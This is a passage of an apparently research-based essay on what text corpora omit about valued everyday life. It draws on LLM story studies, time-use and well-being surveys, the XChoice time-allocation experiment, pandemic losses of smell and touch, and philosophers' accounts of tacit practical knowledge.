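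*Organize the Web* (2025) introduced a tool that allows better counts by sorting web text by topic and format, and applied it to a corpus of 200 billion tokens. The tool's 24 formats include news articles, creative writing and personal blogs, according to *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025). Developers can use the categories to measure the mixture of text in a corpus and to change it.

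Even an exact figure for creative writing's share of a corpus would be an imperfect guide to how much drama the corpus contains. In *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, the spread of narrative scores within a format was 0.89 times the spread across the whole corpus. Squaring that figure suggests that format accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in scores. Plenty of drama evidently appears outside the creative writing category, and some creative writing must contain little of it.

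### Stories written by models

Recent studies mostly find that language models write stories with little trouble in them, which suggests that models don't simply reproduce the selection habits of their training data. Rettberg and Wigers asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries. They specified little beyond the length and nationality, so the model had to supply the events. In most of the stories, somebody lives in or returns to a small town and solves a minor problem by reviving a tradition and organising a community event. Romance is almost absent, and real conflicts appear only in sanitised form. The study had not been peer reviewed when it appeared, and it covers only one small model and one prompt.

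These stories celebrate neighbours and home, but they still depend on unusual events. The town faces a drought or a developer before anyone appreciates it, and the happy ending is a festival. Such stories may therefore add little of the ordinary life that a corpus lacks.

Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, measured relationships in science-fiction stories by linking characters who appeared in the same short passage. They scored each link 1 if the passage's tone was positive and −1 if it was negative. The average was −0.06 in human stories and between 0.24 and 0.66 in stories by four language models. The human stories came from Project Gutenberg, so the comparison is partly between older and recent science fiction. All four models are also now old.

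In a larger study called *StoryScope*, Jenna Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) controlled the premise. They derived prompts from 10,272 published short stories that those prompts could have produced, then gave them to five models released in late 2025 and early 2026. Models and people still told the stories differently, even with roughly the same starting point.

| Feature | Model stories | Human stories |
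|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| No subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Ends in inner understanding or acceptance | 47% | 27% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 38% | 59% |
| Conveys emotion mainly through the body | 81% | 38% |

Google's Gemini 3 Flash, one of the five models that wrote the stories, also scored all of them, though its answers agreed well with human checks on a sample. The stories were tidy more than cheerful, and Gemini labelled the settings of 88 per cent of its own stories bleak and oppressive. The physical detail is not about comfort either. In Russell and colleagues' example, a tightening chest and cold sweat replace the word "afraid".

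Sui and colleagues tested how long a story's ending stays hard to predict. At successive points in each story, a language model wrote 100 possible endings, and the tension score was the share that didn't match the real ending. Stories from the *New Yorker* averaged 0.77, and stories by ten leading models averaged 0.63. Over the last fifth of the text, the scores were 0.61 and 0.22. Two collections of amateur stories scored 0.31 and 0.38 over the same stretch, so much of that gap is between *New Yorker* writers and all the others, including amateurs. The models' stories may also have scored lower because a language model can predict other models' endings more easily. Five human readers broadly agreed with the scores, but they rated only six stories, all generated by models.

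It is not clear why the stories come out like this. Elkins suggests that safety training and training on people's preferences may discourage conflict, but treats this as an untested hypothesis. Elkins also reports that the same model writes very different fiction depending on how people use it. *Fabula* (2026) describes an experiment in which models further trained on particular authors' work wrote short prose that succeeded with expert judges who didn't know its source. A model's default stories are therefore a poor guide to what it learned from the corpus. It may have learned a great deal about human conflict even if those stories contain little of it.

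## Everyday activities people value but seldom describe

People who would never write about last night's dinner will describe it if an interviewer asks what they did that evening. Social scientists have collected such accounts for decades, mostly to study work, health and happiness. Their surveys cover the ordinary hours that text corpora tend to leave out, so they provide a separate estimate of how people spend their days and how those activities feel.

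### Recording an ordinary day

A time-use diary is a survey record of what a person did during a day and for how long. For the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 Americans aged 15 or over in 2025. They asked each person to go through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m., and say how long each activity lasted and, usually, where it happened and who else was there. Respondents have to account for all 24 hours, and they can't pick an interesting day because the survey's staff choose it in advance.

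A basic diary doesn't record feelings. *Child Care Time, Parents' Well-Being, and Gender* describes how the American survey in 2010 also chose three activities at random from each completed diary and asked how the person had felt during them.

Experience sampling means asking people at moments during the day what they are doing and how they feel. A phone or handheld computer prompts them and they answer at once, so they have almost nothing to remember. But the prompts interrupt people, the studies are expensive, and researchers learn nothing about the hours between prompts.

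Daniel Kahneman and four colleagues devised a cheaper alternative, the day reconstruction method, in *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004). Participants first divide the previous day into episodes, such as eating breakfast or driving to work, in a diary that nobody else will read. They then rate how they felt in each episode. According to *As cold as a fish?*, the separate first phase is meant to stop people from concentrating on the most memorable events.

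People's memories of an experience can differ from how it felt at the time. Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, describe an experiment in which people held a hand in water at 14°C. After a minute, their average pain rating was 8.4 out of 14. Over the next 30 seconds, the water warmed by one degree and the rating fell to about 6.5. When people later judged such experiences as a whole, they gave great weight to the worst moment and the end, and ignored how long the pain had lasted.

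The experiment concerned pain, but if memory treats pleasure in the same way, it further limits what reaches text, because people write most accounts of their lives from memory. Three hours of good company might then leave hardly more of an impression than one hour, and a steady pleasure with no peak and no particular ending would leave the weakest impression.

Day reconstruction also relies on memory, but only of the day before. Kahneman and Krueger compared its results for tiredness with those of a separate experience-sampling study. The two sets of results followed almost the same curve, with people least tired around noon.

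### Where the hours go

In 2025, Americans slept for an average of nine hours a day, including naps and time lying awake. They watched television for 2.6 hours, did about two hours of household activities, and ate and drank for 1.2 hours. They socialized for 35 minutes, down from 41 in 2015. They worked for only three hours because the average includes weekends, students and retired people. The figures include no data from October and early November, when a government shutdown stopped the interviews.

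The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts only a person's main activity at any time, except for some childcare. It records a long dinner with friends as eating, and the friends appear only in the answer about who was present. The 35 minutes of socializing therefore leave out much of the time people spend in company. About 3 per cent of people have no eating or drinking in their diaries. Very few of them can have gone a whole day without food and water. They probably ate while working or driving and recorded only the main activity.

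Surveys are even more likely to miss short activities. Schumann, Reynaud and colleagues (2023), in *A multi-sourced data and agent-based approach for complementing Time Use Surveys*, point out that these surveys typically divide the day into ten-minute episodes, so boiling a kettle may never appear. The American survey asks for durations instead, but people still describe their days in large pieces. In a similar telephone survey, Krueger (2007) found that the average respondent reported 17.8 episodes for the whole day. Schumann and colleagues also describe a mother who was sorting clean laundry and broke off 18 times in just under two hours, mostly to look after her children. She might have reported all of this as "laundry" in a diary.

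Text records some brief acts better than time-use diaries do. A hug takes a few seconds and would probably not appear in a diary, but "hugged" is common in Gordon and Van Durme's web data. Diaries add the activities that last long enough to be recorded but are too ordinary for people to write about otherwise.

### What people enjoy

In the original day reconstruction study, 909 employed women in Texas rated nine feelings from 0 to 6 for each episode of the previous day. Kahneman and Krueger summarise the ratings as net affect, the average of the three positive feelings minus the average of the six negative ones:

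$$A = \frac{p_1 + p_2 + p_3}{3} - \frac{n_1 + \dots + n_6}{6}$$

They also report the U-index, the proportion of time in which a person's strongest feeling was a negative one. An activity can be unpleasant by this measure even when its net affect is positive. Suppose a woman at dinner rates her positive feelings 5, 5 and 4, but rates worry 6 because her son is late, and every other negative feeling 0. Her net affect is 3.7, close to the average for watching television, but the U-index counts the whole dinner as unpleasant. An advantage of the U-index is that it isn't affected if one person uses the top of the scale more freely than another.

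The table sets the Texas ratings beside the American diary figures for 2025.

| Activity | Minutes a day, US, 2025 | Net affect, Texas | U-index, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | not given separately | 4.83 | 4.0% |
| Socializing (after work, in Texas) | 35 | 4.15 | 7.3% |
| Relaxing | 21 | 3.96 | 7.8% |
| Eating (dinner, in Texas) | 73 | 3.94 | 7.4% |
| Watching television | 157 | 3.65 | 9.5% |
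| Cooking | 43 | 3.27 | 13.8% |
| Housework | 34 | 2.99 | 16.1% |
| Childcare | 22 | 2.99 | 19.9% |
| Working | 182 | 2.68 | 21.1% |

The columns describe different people, since the diaries cover everyone aged 15 or over and the ratings come from employed women in Texas about two decades earlier. The definitions differ too. The Texas women spent 2.2 hours a day relaxing, about six times the American average for 2025, partly because their study counted an episode under every activity that took place during it. The order within each column is more reliable than any comparison across a row.

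Company seems to matter as much as the activity. The morning commute had the lowest net affect of all 19 activities in the study, at 2.09, but commuting with someone else was about as pleasant as the average for the day. A text that mentions only the commute would omit the company that made it bearable.

Phones later made experience sampling possible with far more people. For *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010) analysed answers from 2,250 adults, who rated how they felt from 0 to 100 at random moments and chose what they were doing from 22 activities. They were happiest when making love, exercising or talking, and least happy when resting, working or using a home computer (Harvard, 2010). In Britain, Alex Bryson and George MacKerron used answers from the Mappiness app for *Are You Happy While You Work?* (2017). Paid work ranked below every other activity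 on the app's list of 40 for happiness, except being ill in bed.

However, what people were doing accounted for only 4.6 per cent of the variation in a person's happiness from one moment to another, while whether their minds were wandering, and to what, accounted for 10.8 per cent. Killingsworth and Gilbert conclude that what people are thinking about predicts their happiness better than what they are doing. Even a corpus that mentioned every dinner would therefore reveal little about which dinners people enjoyed, unless it also included what was on their minds.

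The studies disagree about rest. Relaxing ranked third of the 19 activities in Texas, but resting was near the bottom in the phone study. *What does a good day look like?*, a newer analysis of the American Time Use Survey, found that the more time people spent relaxing, the less likely they were to have a better-than-typical day. The wording may explain part of the disagreement, because "relaxing" implies that the rest is pleasant. People also rest when they are ill or have nobody to see, in which case the bad day is the reason they rest.

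The same analysis found that days with half an hour of socializing were more likely to be good than days with none, but that more than two hours added little. The chance of a good day kept rising with time spent with friends, up to five or six hours. It did not change with up to six hours of work, but fell rapidly beyond that. These are associations, and the models classified days with at most 63 per cent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

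### Time and enjoyment as measures of value

A value learner that multiplied the hours in these surveys by enjoyment would probably misjudge how much people value each activity. For the Texas women, work would score 18.5 points a day, dinner 3.2 and sex 1.1. Few of them would agree that work was worth nearly six times as much as dinner, or that they should give up sex before giving up an hour of work. People work for as long as their jobs require, and they do it partly for the pay, which a rating of how they felt while working hardly reflects.

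Enjoyment alone would also be a misleading measure of what people value. Childcare was rated less enjoyable than using a computer for leisure, but parents clearly don't value the computer more than their children. *Accounting for the Richness of Daily Activities* added questions about people's thoughts to the day reconstruction method, and found that people considered work and time with children rewarding even though both were relatively low in pleasure.

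Childcare also gets higher ratings in surveys that ask people in general terms how much they enjoy it. Kahneman and Krueger think that such questions remind parents that children are a desirable part of their lives, and that some parents feel they ought to enjoy looking after them. They treat the higher ratings as biased, which is fair if the aim is to measure how parents feel while looking after children. But the general answer may be more relevant for learning what people value. Text contains both kinds of evidence, from tributes to motherhood to complaints about bath time, and a system that averaged them would misjudge both how childcare feels and how much parents value it.

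Sleep is the hardest case because it takes up more than a third of the day, yet nobody can rate how they feel while asleep. Killingsworth and Gilbert contacted people only in their waking hours. The benefit of sleep appears in the rest of the day. In preliminary results from the Texas study, sleep quality had a correlation of 0.30 with net affect and 0.29 with satisfaction with life, while household income had correlations of 0.06 and 0.20. People who sleep well may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that sleep made them feel better or more satisfied. But it suggests that a learner that scored each activity only by how it felt at the time would miss most of the value of sleep.

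### How to compare days with text

None of these researchers counted how often people write about the activities, so the table has no column for mentions. Counting single words would not measure this, because "dinner" also appears in restaurant menus and hotel listings, and "we sat in the kitchen until eleven" describes an evening of company without naming it. A proper comparison would use Gordon and Van Durme's approach to crashes, with diaries in place of accident statistics.

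Researchers would first choose a few hundred narrow activities, because broad categories such as "leisure" combine things that people report at very different rates. The diaries would show how often each activity occurred in a given country and year. A language model could mark each passage in text from the same country and year that reports someone doing the activity, and people would check a sample of its decisions. The reporting rate is the number of reports divided by the number of occurrences.

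The researchers would also need a measure of value that did not depend on time or momentary pleasure. They could ask people how much pay they would give up to keep an activity in their week, or which of two they would rather lose. Then they could fit an equation such as

$$\log r_a = \beta_0 + \beta_1 v_a + \beta_2 s_a + \varepsilon_a$$

where $r_a$ is the reporting rate of activity $a$, $v_a$ is how much people value it, $s_a$ is how surprising a report of it would be and $\varepsilon_a$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If people write more about what they value, as Gordon and Van Durme suggested, $\beta_1$ should be clearly positive. If it were close to zero, the amount of text about an activity would say little about its value once surprise was taken into account. The activities with high values and low reporting rates would be the taken-for-granted goods, and researchers could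 test whether models give them too little weight.

### How language models divide up a day

Another approach is to compare the trained model, rather than the corpus, with the diaries. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for five language models in *XChoice*, using diaries from 4,307 Americans. They gave each model a short profile of each person and asked it to divide the 1,440 minutes in a day between work, leisure, sleep and personal care, and "other".

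They then estimated the weights that would make each division of the day the best possible choice. Their method assumes that a person picks the times $h_j$ that maximise

$$\sum_j a_j \log h_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j h_j = 1440$$

where $a_j$ is the weight on activity $j$. The logarithm means that each extra minute of an activity adds less than the one before. At the best division, the last minute of every activity must add the same amount, which gives

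$$h_j = 1440 \times \frac{a_j}{\sum_k a_k}$$

An activity's share of the day therefore equals its share of the total weight. The diaries averaged 578 minutes of sleep and personal care, 349 of "other", 266 of leisure and 247 of work, so "other" would have 24 per cent of the weight and work 17 per cent. Qi and colleagues let the weights vary with age, sex, race, education, earnings and marital status, and compared the resulting patterns for people and models.

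Claude 3.7 came closest to the human pattern and Qwen-2.5 was furthest from it. In the diaries, Black respondents spent more time on work, leisure and sleep, relative to "other", than white respondents did. Most models understated or reversed these differences. Married people's diaries showed relatively more time on "other", which the models mostly understated. That result is hard to interpret because the prompt printed in the paper doesn't mention marital status.

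The finding most relevant to everyday goods is that the models consistently gave too little time to "other", often almost none. Qi and colleagues call it a residual category and don't list its contents. But everything in the 2025 American figures apart from work, leisure and personal care adds up to 343 minutes, very close to their 349 for "other", so the category almost certainly includes meals, cooking, shopping, housework and looking after children.

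That looks like underweighting, but the experiment can't establish it. The models were told to maximise happiness, whereas the people in the survey had to work and clean, so a model that cut the housework might have been following its instructions sensibly. The label "other" also matters, because someone dividing a day between work, leisure, sleep and "other" might count dinner as leisure and leave little for the last category. A fairer test would name the activities and ask the models to predict what a particular person did.

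The comparison also sets typical days, which the models described mostly in round numbers, against real days recorded in diaries. At least a quarter of the diaries contain no work, because people had the day off or were ill, so it is not surprising that the models' answers varied less. All five models also date from early 2025 or before.

Qi and colleagues tried to correct the weights by giving two of the models passages from research on how people spend their time. For married people, GPT-4o's similarity to the human pattern rose from 0.28 to 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match, while DeepSeek-V3's fell from 0.70 to about zero. The experiment doesn't show whether the passages gave GPT-4o new information or prompted it to use information it already represented.

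### Whose days go unwritten

Averages also hide differences between people, some of whom rarely write about their days. In American homes with a child under six, adults spend 2.3 hours a day on childcare as their main activity and another 5.3 hours responsible for a child while doing something else. An ordinary diary would therefore leave out about 70 per cent of their childcare. The American figures include this time only because interviewers ask about it separately, which they do only for children under 13.

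Carers also have less time to write. Employed adults with a child under six have 3.2 hours of leisure a day, compared with 4.5 for those without children at home. Parents post often in online forums, but a parent with little time is more likely to write about a baby's fever than about an hour when the baby slept on her shoulder.

Babies cannot describe their own experience. For its time-use survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics interviews nobody under 15 and does not let one member of a household answer for another, so the survey also misses adults who are too ill or confused to answer. Almost everything a corpus contains about infants comes from adults, who write about feeding and sleep largely as problems to solve. A baby who stops crying when someone picks her up clearly shows what she wants, but that becomes text only if an adult describes it.

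Interviews can supply much of the missing information about people who speak but seldom write. In *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being*, 1,560 adults in and around Jodhpur, India, reconstructed part of the previous day aloud, using a version of the method that takes at most 15 minutes. A larger project, *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience*, used a short version with 47,222 adults in seven countries, including Ghana, India and Mexico. In most of these countries, people's feelings improved over the day.

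But these interviews produce ratings and durations, with very little text for a language model to learn from. Most of what a corpus contains about communities with little writing of their own comes from visitors, such as missionaries, officials and anthropologists. Visitors record ordinary things that local people would think too obvious to mention. But they most readily notice what is different from home, so they may describe a wedding in detail and say little about an evening meal that resembles their own.

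## Goods noticed only when they are lost

Visitors notice what differs from home, and people whose lives have changed notice what differs from before. A man who has smelled coffee every morning for thirty years has no reason to write about it, because he expects the smell. If the coffee smells of nothing one morning, he will be surprised and will probably tell somebody.

When a man loses a familiar smell, the loss can help a value learner in two ways. If he minds, that is evidence that he valued the smell, and if he writes about it, the smell appears in text, perhaps for the first time in his life. But he might write about the change without minding it, or miss the smell badly and tell only his wife.

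Until 2020, researchers could rarely study ordinary people losing such goods. *Social touch deprivation during the COVID-19 pandemic and reduced well-being* points out that depriving people of touch would be ethically dubious, so earlier findings came from orphanages, foster care and animals. Then pandemic restrictions deprived millions of people at once of several everyday goods, and the virus caused many people to lose their sense of smell.

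### Writing about lost smell

Beauchamp (2022) notes in *This Candle Has No Smell* that people seldom discuss smell online. This made loss of smell, one of the most distinctive symptoms of Covid-19, hard to trace there, so he looked for it in complaints about candles. According to Northeastern University's *There is no scent*, he took up the question after a Twitter user posted screenshots of Amazon reviews in December 2021. The reviewers complained that their Yankee Candles had no scent, and one was embarrassed because the candle had been a gift.

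Beauchamp's team analysed 9,837 reviews of four of the brand's best-selling candles. In *Bad candle reviews could help track covid-19 cases*, Stokel-Walker (2022) reported that negative reviews may indicate how many people in the community have Covid-19, and could even predict surges. If so, complaints about missing smells rose as more people lost their sense of smell, but the reviewers blamed the candles. A system that took the reviews literally would learn that the candles were faulty and miss that the reviewers had lost their sense of smell. People who buy scented candles also already have a reason to write about scent, so the reviews don't show that anyone began to mention other smells, such as those of their house or their children.

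People wrote about losing their sense of smell in a Facebook support group that the charity AbScent set up in March 2020, which had over 9,000 active members by September. Burges Watson, Campbell and colleagues (2021) asked the group four questions and sorted the answers by theme in *Altered smell and taste*. An open question about members' experience of smell loss drew over 100 posts, a question about food drew 213, one about intimate relationships drew 91, and one about body odour drew 595.

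Members admitted that they had paid little attention to smell "until it was gone". One could no longer smell the house and no longer felt at home in it. Another felt that a boyfriend had become a stranger, and a nurse could no longer notice an infected wound by its smell. Several said they were afraid of smelling bad themselves, since they had no way to check.

They also found the experience hard to describe. They tried "sewer", "cat food", "sweet and grassy" and many other descriptions for the distorted smells that often follow a complete loss, and over time the group settled on "the Covid smell". Medical terms helped too, because relatives found a named condition harder to dismiss. Through loss, people therefore gained new words and a reason to use the ones they had, although "the Covid smell" means little to anyone who hasn't smelled it.

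The numbers of posts measure how readily members answered, not how much they would have written unasked. Burges Watson and colleagues chose the subject because similar complaints kept appearing in the group, and *Patients' Perspectives on Qualitative Olfactory Dysfunction* (Parker, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) analysed unsolicited social media posts. Still, people join a support group because they are having trouble, so those who lost their sense of smell for two weeks and hardly minded are unlikely to be in it.

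A language model can learn from the published article and its quotations, but probably not from most of what members of the AbScent group wrote. The group is closed, and Burges Watson and colleagues withheld the answers they did not quote because search engines might have led readers to the people who wrote them.

### Touch and casual company

*Social touch deprivation during COVID-19* (von Mohr, Kirsch and Fotopoulou, 2021) surveyed 1,746 people online in April and May 2020. It excluded 256 who reported a psychiatric diagnosis, and most of the remaining 1,490 lived in the UK. Participants rated three kinds of touch from 0 to 100: intimate touch (kisses, hugs and caresses from a partner or close family), friendly touch (such as hugs from friends) and professional touch (including handshakes at work). The first two columns below are calculated from the averages and changes in the paper.

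| Kind of touch | Before the pandemic | In the past week | Wanted in the past week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | 62 | 42 | 70 |
| Friendly | 53 | 5 | 51 |
| Professional | 40 | 3 | 24 |

People had lost nearly all friendly and professional touch. They wanted almost as much friendly touch as before, but little more than half as much professional touch. If they had simply missed whatever they were used to, the last column would look more like the first. Fear of infection may have put them off shaking hands, but it should have put them off hugging friends too.

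The figure of 70 for intimate touch is harder to interpret, because some people may have wanted more of it all along. The same problem applies to other surveys. Participants in *Affective touch perception and longing for touch during the COVID-19 pandemic* averaged 7.70 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant they were getting as much touch as they wanted. In *Longing for Touch and Quality of Life during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, 83 per cent longed for touch. Ratings from the pandemic alone can't show how much of this longing was new.

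In the survey by von Mohr and colleagues, the loss of touch was only weakly linked to distress. It accounted for 2 per cent of the variation in anxiety and 3 per cent of the variation in loneliness. Only the loss of intimate touch was linked to either, and its link with anxiety disappeared once the researchers controlled for loneliness. A value learner that looked only for signs of distress would have found little evidence that people missed their friends' hugs, but it could have found out by asking them what they wanted.

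The restrictions also ended a lot of talk with acquaintances, such as Grice's chat over the wall. *Weak ties and the value of social connections for autistic people* reports interviews with autistic people about the restrictions of 2020. Most had deeply missed social contact, including incidental contact with acquaintances and strangers, and some of them had at first welcomed the isolation. The article also cites a large German sample in which people's circles of acquaintances shrank more than their circles of close friends. In *It’s Easily the Lowest I’ve Ever, Ever Got to*, a study of young adults in the UK, one participant regretted losing people they used to see at college every day, though they had never been close friends.

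Both studies relied on interviews, so they show that people could describe the loss when asked, not that they wrote about it. Search data are a little closer to unprompted evidence. *Mental Health During the First Year of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Aknin, De Neve and colleagues, 2022) reviews research that tracked Google searches from January 2019 to April 2020. Searches for loneliness rose in Western Europe in the first few weeks of lockdown and then returned to their usual level, but they did not rise significantly in the United States. Someone who searches for "loneliness" has named a feeling, but may not know that they partly miss the woman at the bakery.

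### Giving up chocolate, and imagining a life without one's partner

Nobody randomly assigned people's losses in the pandemic, but experimenters can randomly assign the loss of small pleasures. In *Give It Up* (Quoidbach and Dunn, 2013), 55 students ate a piece of chocolate in the laboratory on two occasions a week apart. In between, 16 gave up chocolate, 18 took home about two pounds of it with instructions to eat as much as they comfortably could, and 21 got no instructions.

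At the second tasting, students who had abstained from chocolate savoured it more, scoring 5.08 out of 7, compared with 4.03 for those given plenty and 4.31 for those given no instructions. They were also in a better mood. The savouring score combined four measures, including whether students planned to tell a friend about the chocolate. Telling a friend is close to writing about an experience, but the article reports only the combined score, so it doesn't show whether abstaining affected that measure.

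The comparison with students who got no instructions is essential. The effect of abstaining is the change among abstainers minus the change in that control group:

$$(A_2 - A_1) - (C_2 - C_1) = 0.33 - (-0.75) = 1.08$$

where $A$ and $C$ are the average savouring scores of the two groups and the subscripts mark the first and second tastings. The abstainers' own rise of 0.33 was not statistically significant. Most of the effect consists of a decline that they avoided and the others did not. The experiment also lost people unevenly, since 7 of the 23 students who began the week without chocolate failed to return, compared with 2 of the other 41. Perhaps some of them had missed chocolate too much to finish.

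Students can imagine never having had a family, though no researcher could ethically take theirs away for a week. In *It's a Wonderful Life* (2008), Koo, Algoe and colleagues asked students to choose something they were grateful for, such as their health or somebody's support. Some then wrote about how it might never have happened and why it was surprising, while others wrote about why it was bound to happen. In samples of 60 and 120, those who imagined its absence felt better afterwards than the rest, though the differences were modest.

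However, the students did not report being more grateful for the thing itself. In the first of these studies, every group that chose something rated its gratitude between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 7. The exercise changed how they felt for a while, but apparently not how much they thought the thing was worth. A researcher could have found out whether they valued it by asking them, but someone would first have had to think of the question.

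The same researchers then recruited 88 people who had been with a partner for at least five years and were satisfied with the relationship. Writing about how they might never have met their partner raised their satisfaction more than writing about how they did meet. Of 16 others who read about both exercises, 14 would have preferred to write about how they met. Stories of how couples met are common in wedding speeches and magazines. If most people avoid imagining that they never met their partner, few will write about it, even though a reader might learn more from it about what they would hate to lose.

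### Adaptation, contrast and habit

People's feelings recovered from the first shock of the pandemic fairly quickly. In surveys that Aknin and colleagues review, 13.6 per cent of American adults had symptoms of severe distress in April 2020, up from 3.9 per cent in 2018. But a study that followed a group of Americans over time found that their average distress had returned to its earlier level by June. Loneliness hardly changed. In April 2020, 13.8 per cent of Americans were often or always lonely, compared with 11 per cent two years before. In a French sample, emotional well-being rose. Recovery was incomplete in Britain, where about 21 per cent of adults still had marked symptoms of depression in early 2021, roughly double the earlier figure.

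People may value handshakes and hugs a great deal even if they soon feel much as they did before losing them. Their mood may have recovered by the summer of 2020 partly because governments had relaxed many of the rules and people had found substitutes for some of what they had lost. Mood is also a poor guide to whether somebody wants a thing back. A widow may enjoy a film again a year after the funeral, but she would still rather have her husband beside her. To tell adaptation from indifference, researchers would have to ask the same people several times how they felt and what they would give up to recover the good.

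The touch survey gives a hint of how this might turn out. The fitted model implies that people who had been distancing for ten days longer wanted about two points more intimate touch and slightly less professional touch. Perhaps people were getting used to life without handshakes but not without hugs. The survey compared different people at one time, though, so it can't show that anyone's wishes changed.

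Some people also preferred to be without what others missed. One member of the AbScent group reported a better sex life after losing the ability to smell other people. Among touch survey participants, each extra point on a seven-point scale of discomfort with emotional closeness was associated with about 11 points less desire for intimate touch. A value learner would misjudge these people if it assumed that everyone misses these things as much as the average person does.

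A more awkward problem is that many losses came at once. A waiter in April 2020 might have lost his colleagues, his regular customers, his five-a-side football and part of his income in the same week. In *Thriving in a pandemic*, the odds of excellent well-being were 0.39 times as high for New Zealanders who saw other people less often during lockdown as for those whose contact was unchanged, but less contact could have meant any of these losses. To help separate them, researchers could compare what people said they still missed in two similar regions, one that reopened its cafés a month before its sports clubs and one that did the reverse. Random assignment, as in the chocolate experiment, would be better, but it is ethical only for goods that people can safely give up.

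Missing something may also reflect contrast. The abstainers enjoyed chocolate more because they had gone without it. Similarly, a thirsty hiker will talk passionately about water, and he is right about how much he needs it then, but his words are a poor guide to how much he will want later. A study could detect contrast by measuring enjoyment again some weeks after people regained the good.

Distinguishing habit from value requires a different test, because someone who has just quit smoking misses cigarettes intensely but may be delighted a year later to have quit. Researchers could wait until the craving had faded and then offer people what they had given up. People would presumably accept it if they had valued it and refuse it if they had only been used to it. The low wish for professional touch supports the same conclusion, but a free choice after the restrictions ended would be much better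 evidence.

### Losses that nobody writes about

If nobody has lost a good, loss can't prompt anyone to write about it. Every writer, for example, has had thoughts that other people couldn't hear. Novelists have imagined telepaths, so the idea of losing this privacy does appear in books, but no one has written about it from experience. Imagination may also help least with the things people have had longest. In the second study by Koo and colleagues, 11 students chose something that had been in their lives for over 17 years, such as their parents. They rated it 1.91 out of 7 for surprise, compared with 3.96 for more recent things.

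People also stop writing about some losses because they get used to them. By the hundredth morning without a smell, the man with the coffee expects none and has almost nothing new to report, though he may still mind. The 12 people in *Living and Coping with Olfactory and Taste Disorders* had lived with their symptoms for 25 months on average and still described limits on their daily lives, but they were answering interviewers' questions.

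A slow loss may never surprise anyone. If the six-minute drop in Americans' daily socializing was spread evenly over ten years, they socialized three seconds less per day with each passing month, which is too small a change for anyone to notice, let alone write about.

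## Knowing how to live well without being able to say how

Loss can prompt people to write about things they could have described all along. Tacit knowledge about living well is harder to write down, even when the people who have it want to pass it on. A parent may sense that tonight is not the night to ask her son about his exam. If she had to explain how she knew, she might mention that he was quiet, but he is quiet on plenty of evenings when she does ask.

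Several philosophers have argued that nobody could turn this sort of knowledge into a complete set of rules. Even if they are right, a system trained on text might still acquire it, because texts contain much besides rules.

### Aristotle on experience

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls good judgment about how to live *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. It requires knowledge of particular things as well as general truths. Someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do a patient less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thinks a young person can be an excellent mathematician but not yet practically wise, because particulars become familiar only through years of experience.

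Aristotle also doubts that rules of conduct can be exact. Anyone can get angry, but it is hard to be angry with the right person, to the right degree and at the right time. No formula determines how far someone can stray from this before they deserve blame, and he leaves that judgment to perception.

Near the end of the *Ethics*, Aristotle remarks that people don't become doctors by reading medical textbooks, though the books help readers who already have experience. He still advises people to listen to what the old and experienced say, even when they can't prove it. A corpus contains plenty of their sayings, but a reader needs experience to apply them. "Many hands make light work" and "too many cooks spoil the broth" are both sound advice about getting help with dinner, and someone who has never cooked with other people may not know which one to follow.

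### Ryle's regress

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1946) gives the best-known argument that practical knowledge doesn't depend on rules. He rejects the view that an act is intelligent only if the person first considers a suitable rule or truth. One of his examples of know-how is behaving properly at a funeral. Suppose a mourner is tactful only because he first thinks of a maxim, such as "say little to the widow". He must also pick that maxim from the many he has heard and see that it suits this widow. He could do either stupidly. If doing them intelligently required a further maxim, he would have to choose and apply that one intelligently too, and so on, so he could never begin.

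Ryle makes the same point about chess. A good player might tell a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of, and the poor player might memorize them all and still play badly. The poor player could recite the right maxim without recognizing when to use it.

Ryle thinks it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, and that good cooks can extract recipes from what they do. But in his view the skill comes first, and the rules are for learners, whom he compares to toddlers holding on to banisters. Dougherty writes in *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How* that ethical questions helped draw Ryle to the subject and interested him throughout his career.

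Ryle also says that people can know how to behave without knowing how to give good advice, which takes the further abilities to abstract, to express and to impress. If he is right, the advice in a corpus comes mostly from people with those abilities, who may not be the people who behave best. For example, a grandmother who has kept a quarrelsome family together for forty years may have published nothing.

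### Polanyi's clues and Oakeshott's apprentices

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, summed up tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes his main examples. People can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually can't say how. A witness can help the police assemble a likeness from drawings of noses and hairlines, but only by matching each drawing to the face she remembers, and she can't explain how she does that.

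Polanyi explains this with two kinds of awareness. Someone hammering a nail attends to the nail, which he calls focal awareness. She also relies on the feeling of the handle in her palm without attending to it, which he calls subsidiary awareness. A pianist who shifts his attention to his fingers falters. Similarly, the parent at dinner may rely on how her son put down his bag and how long he took to answer, while attending only to his mood.

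The pianist example shows that attending to a clue can interfere with using it. People can still describe such clues afterwards, and printed piano music often has finger numbers above the notes. A patient observer with a video of the dinner could probably list much of what the parent noticed. The observer would find it harder to say how much each clue mattered, or how it would have mattered if the others had been different.

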